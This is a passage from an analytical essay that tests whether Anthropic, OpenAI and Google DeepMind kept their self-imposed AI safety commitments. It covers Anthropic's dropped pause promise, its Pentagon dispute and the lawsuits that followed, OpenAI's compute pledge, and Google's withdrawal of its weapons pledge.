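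Williams and Freund emphasize that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in operation. But the policy no longer lists radiological and nuclear weapons among its risks or refers to cyber operations, and it gives no explanation for either change. The new system depends mostly on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. It has met several of these goals so far. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. It met another goal, to launch ambitious security research projects, within about five weeks of publishing it, so that goal probably required little work.

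### What Anthropic gave up for safety

There is no public record of a pause under the promise, which was in force from September 2023 to February 2026. The clearest cost in those years came from the ASL-3 safeguards, for which Anthropic built filters that check user requests and model responses and tightened security around model weights. It says the policy led it to do this work, and that it applied the safeguards even though it was unsure its models required them. This counts in Anthropic's favor, because a company looking for an excuse would have declared the threshold uncrossed. But Anthropic also describes the costs as "reasonable," and safeguards against biological weapons probably reassured some customers and regulators. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were a net cost to Anthropic.

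Before it adopted the policy, Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude because it did not want to speed up an AI race. It had a version ready in 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* treats this delay as a costly signal because Anthropic gave up revenue it could have earned by releasing first.

In hindsight, Anthropic gave up a great deal by delaying its chatbot, since ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world. Its managers could not have known that in 2022, before any chatbot had been shown to attract 100 million users, so they expected to give up much less. The delay also gave Anthropic a reputation for restraint that helped it hire. Even so, nothing forced the company to wait, and a cynical start-up with no product on the market would have had strong reason to release. The delay is fairly good evidence that its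 founders valued caution then.

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

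Anthropic's spending commitments give one upper limit on the direct cost. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, so six weeks comes to about $8 billion. The real figure must be far lower, because the chips can serve customers or run other experiments in the meantime. The larger cost would be sales lost to competitors, which nobody outside the company can estimate yet.

Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought that a better reputation was worth more than the delay, or that a model worth holding back must be very powerful. But the cost test depends on what Anthropic's managers expected, and they may have expected the share price to fall. They also acted under pressure. Twelve days earlier, a large group of critics had called the company's reputation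 for safety undeserved, and Amodei disclosed the delay in an essay asking for new laws.

The delay is also limited as evidence about the policy. The 2023 promise would have obliged Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were not ready, but in November 2026 it apparently stopped voluntarily, and it can start again when it chooses. The delay may show that Anthropic's leaders still care about the goal (*m* in the model), but it does not show that they are willing to be bound.

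Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Dated board papers would make this claim easier to believe. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Unlike the 2023 promise, this commitment specifies no test that would trigger it.

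Anthropic has also made a pause harder to afford. In 2023 it promised to plan its finances around a possible pause. Version 3.0 contains no such promise, and the company now has roughly $900 billion in long-term spending commitments. A founder who expected to need a pause would have tried to keep its cost, *c*, low.

### How Anthropic advertised the promise

Anthropic made the pause central to its public image. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government, called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was "unilaterally adopting." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Both 2025 editions used the same sentence, and by then the exception for rivals' conduct was in a footnote.

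Williams and Freund conclude that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The gap between the opening sentence and the footnote counts against Anthropic on the marketing test, even though both were public. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it was fairly candid about which parts of the old policy had failed, but the announcement never used the word "pause." Readers had to work out from the new structure, or from Karnofsky's personal post, that Anthropic had withdrawn what it once called the policy's most notable feature.

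On November 18, 2026, two days before Anthropic's public offering closed, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, joined in publishing *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement objects to a "disconnect between Anthropic's public 'safety' branding" and its attempt to build AI that improves itself, arguing that the company warns of this technology while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop the promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

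Some signatories want AI development to go faster, so not all of them can have wanted Anthropic to pause, but they could still agree that the company claimed more than it delivered. The statement is good evidence that the promise had shaped Anthropic's reputation, because people rarely feel misled by a document they never relied on. It is weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions in 2023, since a sincere company that later changed its mind would have provoked the same anger.

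### OpenAI's comparable promises

In July 2023, OpenAI also made a promise about safety research. Over four years, it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. The promise covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured, so growth would have made it easier to keep. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would shrink from 20% of the total to 2%. OpenAI seems to have refused the team even that amount, although no outsider could check the figures or had a right to the computing power.

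Anthropic kept the promise in its written policy for more than two years and then openly withdrew it. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI left its own promise in place but did not carry it out. An unfulfilled promise is harder to detect than an open withdrawal, which is one reason a company that publishes its policy changes can look worse than one that discloses less.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

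OpenAI's clause resembles the exception in Anthropic's version 2.0. Both start with strict requirements and relax them if a competitor misbehaves, whereas Anthropic's version 3.0 starts with weaker requirements and tightens them if competitors behave well or fall behind. On this point, OpenAI's text is now stricter than Anthropic's. But OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor has met the condition, and it can delete the clause as easily as it added it.

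### Outside evaluators and shared limits

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organizations let it remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

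These arrangements address a weakness of the original policy, under which Anthropic judged its own tests. An evaluator who sees internal results and can publish them makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly. Publication also creates a risk that the company cannot fully control, so a company that wanted only good publicity might avoid it. But the evaluators have no power to stop a release. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Unlike a bank, though, a developer that invited its evaluators voluntarily can probably dismiss them, at least once the agreement ends. The first real test of the arrangement will come when an evaluator wants to publish something that would make the company cancel a product launch.

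The two companies also want limits that would apply to everyone. In his November essay, Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also control the pace of the most advanced systems and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

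OpenAI wants to slow the pace too, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, though he offered to collaborate.

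A developer loses almost nothing by making a proposal of this kind until other companies or a legislature accept it. Suppose a developer would lose $10 billion by pausing alone for six months, because its customers would switch to rivals, but only $2 billion if everyone paused. If the reputation gained by proposing a joint pause is worth $3 billion, even a company that cares only about profit should propose one, since it gains $3 billion if the others refuse and $1 billion if they accept. A company that is ahead may gain more, because a common limit could preserve its lead. Sincere and insincere companies therefore have the same reason to make the offer, so it does not help outsiders tell them apart.

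The proposals may still be good policy. If competition keeps any company from stopping alone, a common rule is the right remedy, and Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning obliges it to campaign harder for one. Outsiders could learn more about the companies' motives from what each does next. A company could, for example, support a bill that would delay its own model by more than a competitor's, or place shares in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks the limit. Anthropic describes its recent voluntary actions as first steps toward following its proposed rules before they become law, and the six-week delay is a small step of that kind.

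### Results of the four tests

The cost test gives no firm result for the promise. Anthropic added real safeguards under the policy, at a cost it called reasonable, but it is not known to have paused training while the promise applied. The delay of Claude in 2022 and the delay in November 2026 are better evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give something up for safety. However, the first came before the policy and the second after the promise had ended, and the reputation Anthropic gained may have offset much of the cost.

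Anthropic fails the loosening test. It removed the pause shortly before its most expensive requirements were likely to apply, after several smaller changes that also came close to deadlines. The Risk Reports and public goals are useful, but they don't stop Anthropic from training a model. Signaling would explain this timing, but so would drift, given the sacrifice in 2022 and the huge commercial pressure that followed. The change could also be an honest correction, since Anthropic explained its reasons and kept its existing safeguards. That would be easier to believe if the company had let an outsider decide when competition justified an exception.

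The promise has done poorly on the amendment test since 2023. The chief executive and a staff member propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Most of the people involved in 2026 either owned stock or had colleagues who did. Version 3.2 gave the trust more control over outside reviews, but not over the policy's text.

Anthropic did well on the marketing test by keeping old versions of its policy, logging changes and admitting missed requirements, but it did badly by presenting the pause as the policy's most notable feature while putting an exception in a footnote, and by announcing version 3.0 without saying it had removed the pause. If Fortune's report is accurate, OpenAI's promise of computing power does worse on the cost test, because OpenAI never delivered what it had advertised.

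## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. The same day, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to also drop the company's ban on the military using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. Anthropic kept the ban, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal business.

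### A limit written into contracts

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but always prohibited the two uses that Hegseth later demanded.

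These prohibitions came from a usage policy that customers accept by contract, not from Anthropic's charter. Anthropic could remove them by agreeing to the new terms the Pentagon was demanding. The cost of repeal, *k*, was therefore close to zero.

The limits were also hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. If an agency had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak. The limits restricted what Anthropic agreed to sell much more reliably than what the military could do.

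### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December 4, Amodei discussed the terms by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong one.

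On January 9 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The dispute reached the press that winter, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's affiliates, or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. On February 26 Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do what the Pentagon asked.

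The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic vowed in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* not to change its position. The Pentagon made the supply chain designation official in the first week of March, a step that Fortune (2026) called unprecedented. The talks continued even then, and on March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close here."

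### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so on March 9 Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | A defense procurement provision dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the government's measures | April 8: declined to suspend the designation |
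| Main ruling | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Effect | Blocks the order to federal agencies and the wider ban on contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defense work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The Pentagon had first claimed that the company might tamper with Claude during military operations, but it produced no evidence that this was technically possible. The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that its contracts allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

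Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases.

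Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by June, according to Fortune (2026). Hegseth wrote that the company was out of the building "forever." Yet the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

### Who should set limits on military AI

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." A serious argument supports the accusation. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public cannot remove Amodei. Commanders also need to know beforehand what their tools will do. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If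 that is accurate, an officer might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Amodei's point that surveillance law is outdated is also mainly a reason for Congress to update it.

Anthropic answered that it accepted the Pentagon's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. Michael disputed that it had never objected, because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that operation.

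A supplier that refuses to sell for certain purposes is not commanding a buyer that can go elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. His objection is therefore a good reason to replace Anthropic, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a poor one to forbid a company that makes parts for the military from using Claude in its unrelated business. The objection also has little bearing on sincerity, since a company can be sincere about a limit it has no right to set.

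### The terms OpenAI and xAI accepted

The Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use," according to Anthropic's account in TechInformed. Among Anthropic's competitors, xAI accepted that standard, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the deal included a "safety layer." In a memo to employees obtained by The Information, Amodei called the layer "safety theater," though his opinion should be discounted somewhat because Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

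Anthropic's contract prohibited certain uses, but the company had no technical means of preventing them. A safety layer could in principle stop a request as it happens, which would protect better than an unenforceable clause. However, a company that has agreed to all lawful uses would have trouble defending a filter that blocks one of them. If the layer blocks only illegal requests, it adds a safeguard against abuse, but OpenAI gives up no business it could legally have had. In the model's terms, *c* would be zero and the constraint would not bind.

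The rivals' decisions also show that Anthropic had a convenient excuse to accept the terms. It could have argued that the military would get unrestricted AI anyway, and that a careful supplier would do more good inside the Pentagon than outside. Anthropic had used a similar argument about careless competitors to justify withdrawing its promise to pause.

### What Anthropic could have expected to lose

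The best estimates of *c* come from Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, who gave them to the court within two weeks of the refusal. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone were at risk. Rao thought the government's actions could reduce that year's revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions of dollars." Anthropic had reason to choose high figures because it was trying to show a judge that it would suffer serious harm.

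Amodei knew on February 26 that a wider ban was possible, because Hegseth had threatened one two days earlier. But he could reasonably have doubted that Hegseth would go through with it, or that the courts would allow it. To illustrate with numbers that fit Rao's ranges, suppose he was certain of losing $300 million in Pentagon revenue and saw a 40% chance of losing another $3 billion to a wider ban. His expected loss would be $1.5 billion, about 11% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time.

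Anthropic would have lost less profit than revenue. Demand for Claude was straining its supply of computing power that spring, so it could have sold some of the freed capacity to other customers. Refusing also protected the company from blame if Claude ever helped kill the wrong people.

Reputation is the main reason to doubt that Anthropic expected its refusal to hurt it overall. By late February newspapers were covering the dispute. Giving in would have embarrassed a company known for safety, and some of its researchers might have left. Hegseth and Michael both in effect proposed the signaling explanation. Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling," and Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations.

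The emails are good evidence against the signaling explanation. Amodei was already defending the two limits in private in December, before press coverage had given the company a public audience. He also offered to help with a transition to another supplier, which would have lost Anthropic a large customer without a public fight. Anthropic's managers would have had to be very optimistic to forecast a reputational gain worth 11% of revenue from a decision that was certain to anger the federal government, so they probably expected a net loss.

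They were probably less certain of this than the later penalties suggest. On March 5, Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation plainly covered only their direct work on Pentagon contracts.

### What followed

Anthropic did lose some business. Its lawyer told the court in March that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and that a financial company had paused talks over a $50 million contract, according to ArcaMax. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued in California that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

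The largest losses that Rao feared depended on the wider ban, which Judge Lin suspended after less than a month. But the refusal may also have hurt Anthropic politically in less visible ways. In June Anthropic was also fighting an export control on its technology, and outsiders cannot tell whether the administration would have been more accommodating if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely warn investors about changes in policy, so the warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of the size of the damage.

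Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed draft papers for its public offering, Particle News reports. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers that quarter's growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards, but he blames the quality of its models relative to its rivals', not the Pentagon.

Nobody can say how much of the growth came from people who admired the refusal, and most customers presumably wanted a good model. But if the refusal produced only 5% of the $33 billion rise, it brought in $1.65 billion a year, slightly more than the expected loss in the example.

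The refusal also won Anthropic some unusual allies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side in their personal capacities, which suggests that it had gained respect among the people it wants to hire. This is only indirect evidence of a recruiting advantage, because people who support Anthropic in court would not necessarily accept a job there. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians later urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

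The courts also disagree about what the government was punishing. Judge Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic's public criticism, and that it might well have made a quiet deal after imposing the penalty. If so, Anthropic would have lost little more than the Pentagon's business by refusing in silence, and its other losses came from speaking out. The D.C. Circuit's April order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), instead describes the refusal itself as the impetus. Hegseth's ultimatum matters more than either ruling for judging Amodei's motives, because it made the penalties depend on whether Anthropic accepted the terms.

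### Did Anthropic's structure make it easier to refuse?

The corporate governance scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg think Anthropic's corporate structure mattered in its standoff with the Pentagon. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they distinguish companies that pursue a social mission through their business from companies that earn money for a charity to spend. They put Anthropic in the first group because its trust exists to govern the company, not to collect profits. They argue that OpenAI has belonged in the second group since its 2025 restructuring. Its directors can defend a Pentagon contract as income for the OpenAI Foundation's work on health and disease, whereas Anthropic's directors have to defend the contract itself as good for safe AI.

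The argument is right that the two boards can justify their decisions to themselves in different ways. But OpenAI's directors must also put the mission first on questions of safety and security, so they too had legal grounds to refuse. Public benefit status cannot explain why the companies acted differently either, because both have it.

The counterargument is that Anthropic's founders would have refused under any legal form. They had held back Claude in 2022, before the trust existed. Amodei conducted the negotiations himself, and nothing public suggests the trustees pushed him to refuse. The directors of an ordinary corporation could also have turned down the contract, because courts defer heavily to directors' decisions.

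With so few companies to compare, the effect of Anthropic's structure cannot be separated from that of the founders who chose it. Founders who care about a mission are more likely both to create a trust and to refuse a contract. The structure most plausibly helped by protecting the decision afterward. Worried investors contacted Anthropic, but they had no easy way to replace the board or reverse the refusal. At a company where investors controlled the board, Amodei might have refused and then lost his job. The founders' motives therefore explain the decision to refuse better than the structure does.

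### Results of the four tests

Anthropic's refusal passes the cost test. The expected losses from refusing very probably exceeded the expected gains, and the company could have escaped the constraint by signing. No other episode in Anthropic's history passes the test as clearly. In hindsight the gains may have been larger, but Amodei could not have counted on that in February.

On the loosening test, Anthropic kept the two limits under severe pressure after giving up most of the others. It may have given up the limits it cared less about, or removed restrictions that never made sense for a military customer. Its continued refusal is weaker evidence than its first, because it had since vowed publicly not to change position, which made retreat more embarrassing. The last draft contract would help show how firm the company was, since Michael's phrase "very close" implies that at least one side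 was still changing its position.

The policy does poorly on the amendment test because Anthropic could change it without asking anyone who would have objected. This makes it fragile protection for the public, as a future chief executive could quickly drop it. But nothing held the managers to the policy, and Anthropic stood to profit from changing it, so their decision to keep it is evidence of what they valued.

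Anthropic does fairly well on the marketing test. Its public statements named the same two exceptions as its contracts and made clear that it supported every other lawful military use. Anthropic said less about how little it could do if the military ignored the limits. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its prospectus, even though the refusal was its best example.

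## Google DeepMind's ethics board and weapons pledge

In April 2026, two months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose." Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. DeepMind, the London laboratory at the center of Google's AI research, had reportedly obtained a promise against military use when Google bought it in 2014.

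DeepMind's founders and Google may have had different motives for agreeing to these promises. The founders wanted to limit what their future owner could do. Google, a conventional for-profit company, accepted some limits but kept the practical power to end all of them.

### The 2014 agreement

Google paid $600 million for DeepMind, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*. The year before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, summarizing the profile, reports that the contract prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created."

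The evidence for a military limit is less direct. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned over the April 2026 deal, quotes an interview with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and longtime chief executive. In Turner's account, the interviewer said that the 2014 contract had barred Google from using DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and Hassabis did not dispute it.

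Google and DeepMind did not publish the agreement, so outsiders knew that an ethics board existed but not what it could do. Within weeks of the sale, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on a board. They wondered whether the concern was related to the seven robotics companies Google had bought in a single month, one of which held US military contracts.

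The contract was weak because Google, once it owned DeepMind, controlled both parties and could release itself from its promise. The founders could have avoided this by signing as individuals or giving an outsider the right to sue, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Google may also have found the AGI clause easy to accept. Even a 1% chance of an AGI worth $1 trillion would have made the clause worth $10 billion, many times what Google paid for DeepMind. Google therefore must have thought AGI much less likely than that, expected to influence the board, or doubted that the clause would hold.

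### A secret board and a public one

In 2017 DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said that the internal board dealt with ethical questions about AGI, which he put 10 to 30 years away. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* noted that the board was still secret. No public record shows it making a decision. It may have had none to make, since its main power covered a technology that did not yet exist, but outsiders could not tell whether the board was inactive or nonexistent.

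DeepMind showed that it could set up visible oversight when, in February 2016, it appointed nine outside experts to review its work with Britain's National Health Service. In the DeepMind Health Independent Review (2018), the panel set out 12 principles against which it planned to judge the company every year. It also told DeepMind that being "good enough" was not sufficient for a company so close to Google. The panel published its criticism of the company that had appointed it, which gave outsiders something to check. Google may have insisted on secrecy for the AGI board, or DeepMind may have preferred it, but in either case nobody outside could assess the more important of the two boards.

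### The attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), the options included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Google called off the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

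That board could not do what the 2014 agreement had promised, because executives whose pay and careers depend on Google are poorly placed to keep a valuable technology from it. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an effort to avoid falling behind in the AI race. DeepMind's researchers were now building products for Google to sell, regardless of any intellectual property terms that remained in the 2014 contract.

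### What a failed attempt shows

The founders never got the structure they wanted, so nobody can observe whether they would have kept to it. But how they sought it is evidence about their motives.

The public heard about the talks mainly through leaks, which counts against the idea that DeepMind's founders were performing for the public. If they had wanted public credit for restraint, they could have announced their proposal in 2016 and blamed Google for rejecting it. They might still have wanted to impress a smaller audience, such as researchers who would join DeepMind only if its leaders seemed to be resisting Google. A rumor of private talks would be enough for that, and less risky than a public quarrel with their employer.

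The length of the talks is also evidence against signaling, though weaker. Google had already paid for the company, and asking it for independence year after year used up goodwill that the founders needed to get computing power and staff. Founders interested only in appearances would probably have stopped sooner.

However, managers often want independence from head office for reasons unrelated to safety, and they too would negotiate patiently and in private. Secrecy and persistence therefore help to rule out signaling but cannot distinguish self-binding from a desire for autonomy. The terms of the proposals might, because a partial spinout could have given the founders shares and more freedom, whereas a nonprofit form would have limited both their earnings and Google's. If the drafts show that the founders gave up the spinout to save the nonprofit form, that would be good evidence of self-binding.

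Seip's remark that people in politics try to bind others fits much of this history, since the founders were mostly trying to restrain Google. But under the AGI clause, an independent board with sole control of AGI would have taken control from the founders too. Whether the board would have been independent of the founders depends on who sat on it, which both companies withheld.

The sources also lean toward the founders' account. Most of the people interviewed for the *1843* profile spoke anonymously. Sebastian Mallaby's book on Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Such interviews help reconstruct what happened, but people tend to describe their own motives generously years later. Turner, who had less reason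 to flatter Hassabis, also writes that Hassabis fought Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep a future AGI from being tied to Google's profits, and lost.

The founders' timing is harder to excuse. They had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. Afterward their only serious threat was to leave, but Hassabis stayed and took charge of the merged laboratory. He may have believed he could do more good inside Google, but people who have stopped caring about a limit also give that reason.

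### The pledge Google made after Project Maven

Google's own constraint began with an employee protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon program in which the company used machine learning to identify and classify objects in images, including drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) cites Maven as an example of how defense contracts can cause tension between a technology company's staff and its managers. In 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract and published its AI Principles, which EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) describes as a response to the outcry.

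The principles listed four "Applications we will not pursue": technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons meant mainly to injure people or directly help injure them, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms," and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* notes that the pledge set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft.

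DeepMind and its founders signed a separate public pledge in 2018, along with Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist. The signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner does not list Google among the signatories, so the pledge committed the laboratory and the individuals but not the laboratory's owner.

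In 2018, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, which it might well have lost to a competitor. If it had one chance in ten of winning and would have kept 20% of the revenue as profit, the bid was worth about $200 million in expected profit. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $137 billion that year. Google also said that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so its principles may not have been decisive. Meanwhile, anger among its engineers threatened to cost it much more than the bid was worth. Google probably gave up some profit, but it is doubtful that the company expected a net cost.

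### Why Google removed it

On February 4, 2025, Google rewrote its AI principles and deleted the list of uses it had pledged to avoid, which included weapons and surveillance. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list was still online on January 30. In the new text, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align the technology with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025).

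Google gave a geopolitical reason. Its spokesperson referred reporters to a blog post, co-written by Hassabis, which argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Hassabis later said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted.

This argument is serious, because someone who thought in 2018 that democracies had little need of military AI could honestly have changed their mind by 2025. But the argument supports a narrower pledge better than it supports no pledge. Google could have allowed missile defense and intelligence work and kept its ban on weapons that choose human targets by themselves. Instead it replaced a list of forbidden uses with a promise to weigh benefits against harms. Turner objects that a principle is a commitment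 you make in advance so that you cannot talk yourself out of it later, which is close to the definition of self-binding.

The timing also suggests a commercial and political explanation. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. In the model's terms, the profit Google would forgo by keeping the pledge, *c*, was rising because the Pentagon wanted to buy AI, while the reputational gain, *b*, was shrinking, at least in Washington. Repeal cost almost nothing, since Google only had to edit a web page. A company that cared only about profit would have kept the pledge in 2018 and dropped it around 2025.

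### The contracts that followed

Within four months of the change, Google announced that its isolated cloud systems had authorization for classified defense work and that customers could run Gemini on them. Such approvals take time, so Google had probably started preparing before it deleted the pledge. Its main decisions about military AI were these:

| Date | Contract or program | Google's decision |
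|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Project Maven | Did not renew |
| 2018 | Pentagon contract worth $10 billion | Dropped its bid |
| July 2025 | Prototypes of military AI tools, up to $200 million | Accepted |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil, a chatbot portal for Pentagon staff | Supplied Gemini |
| February 2026 | $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms | Withdrew |
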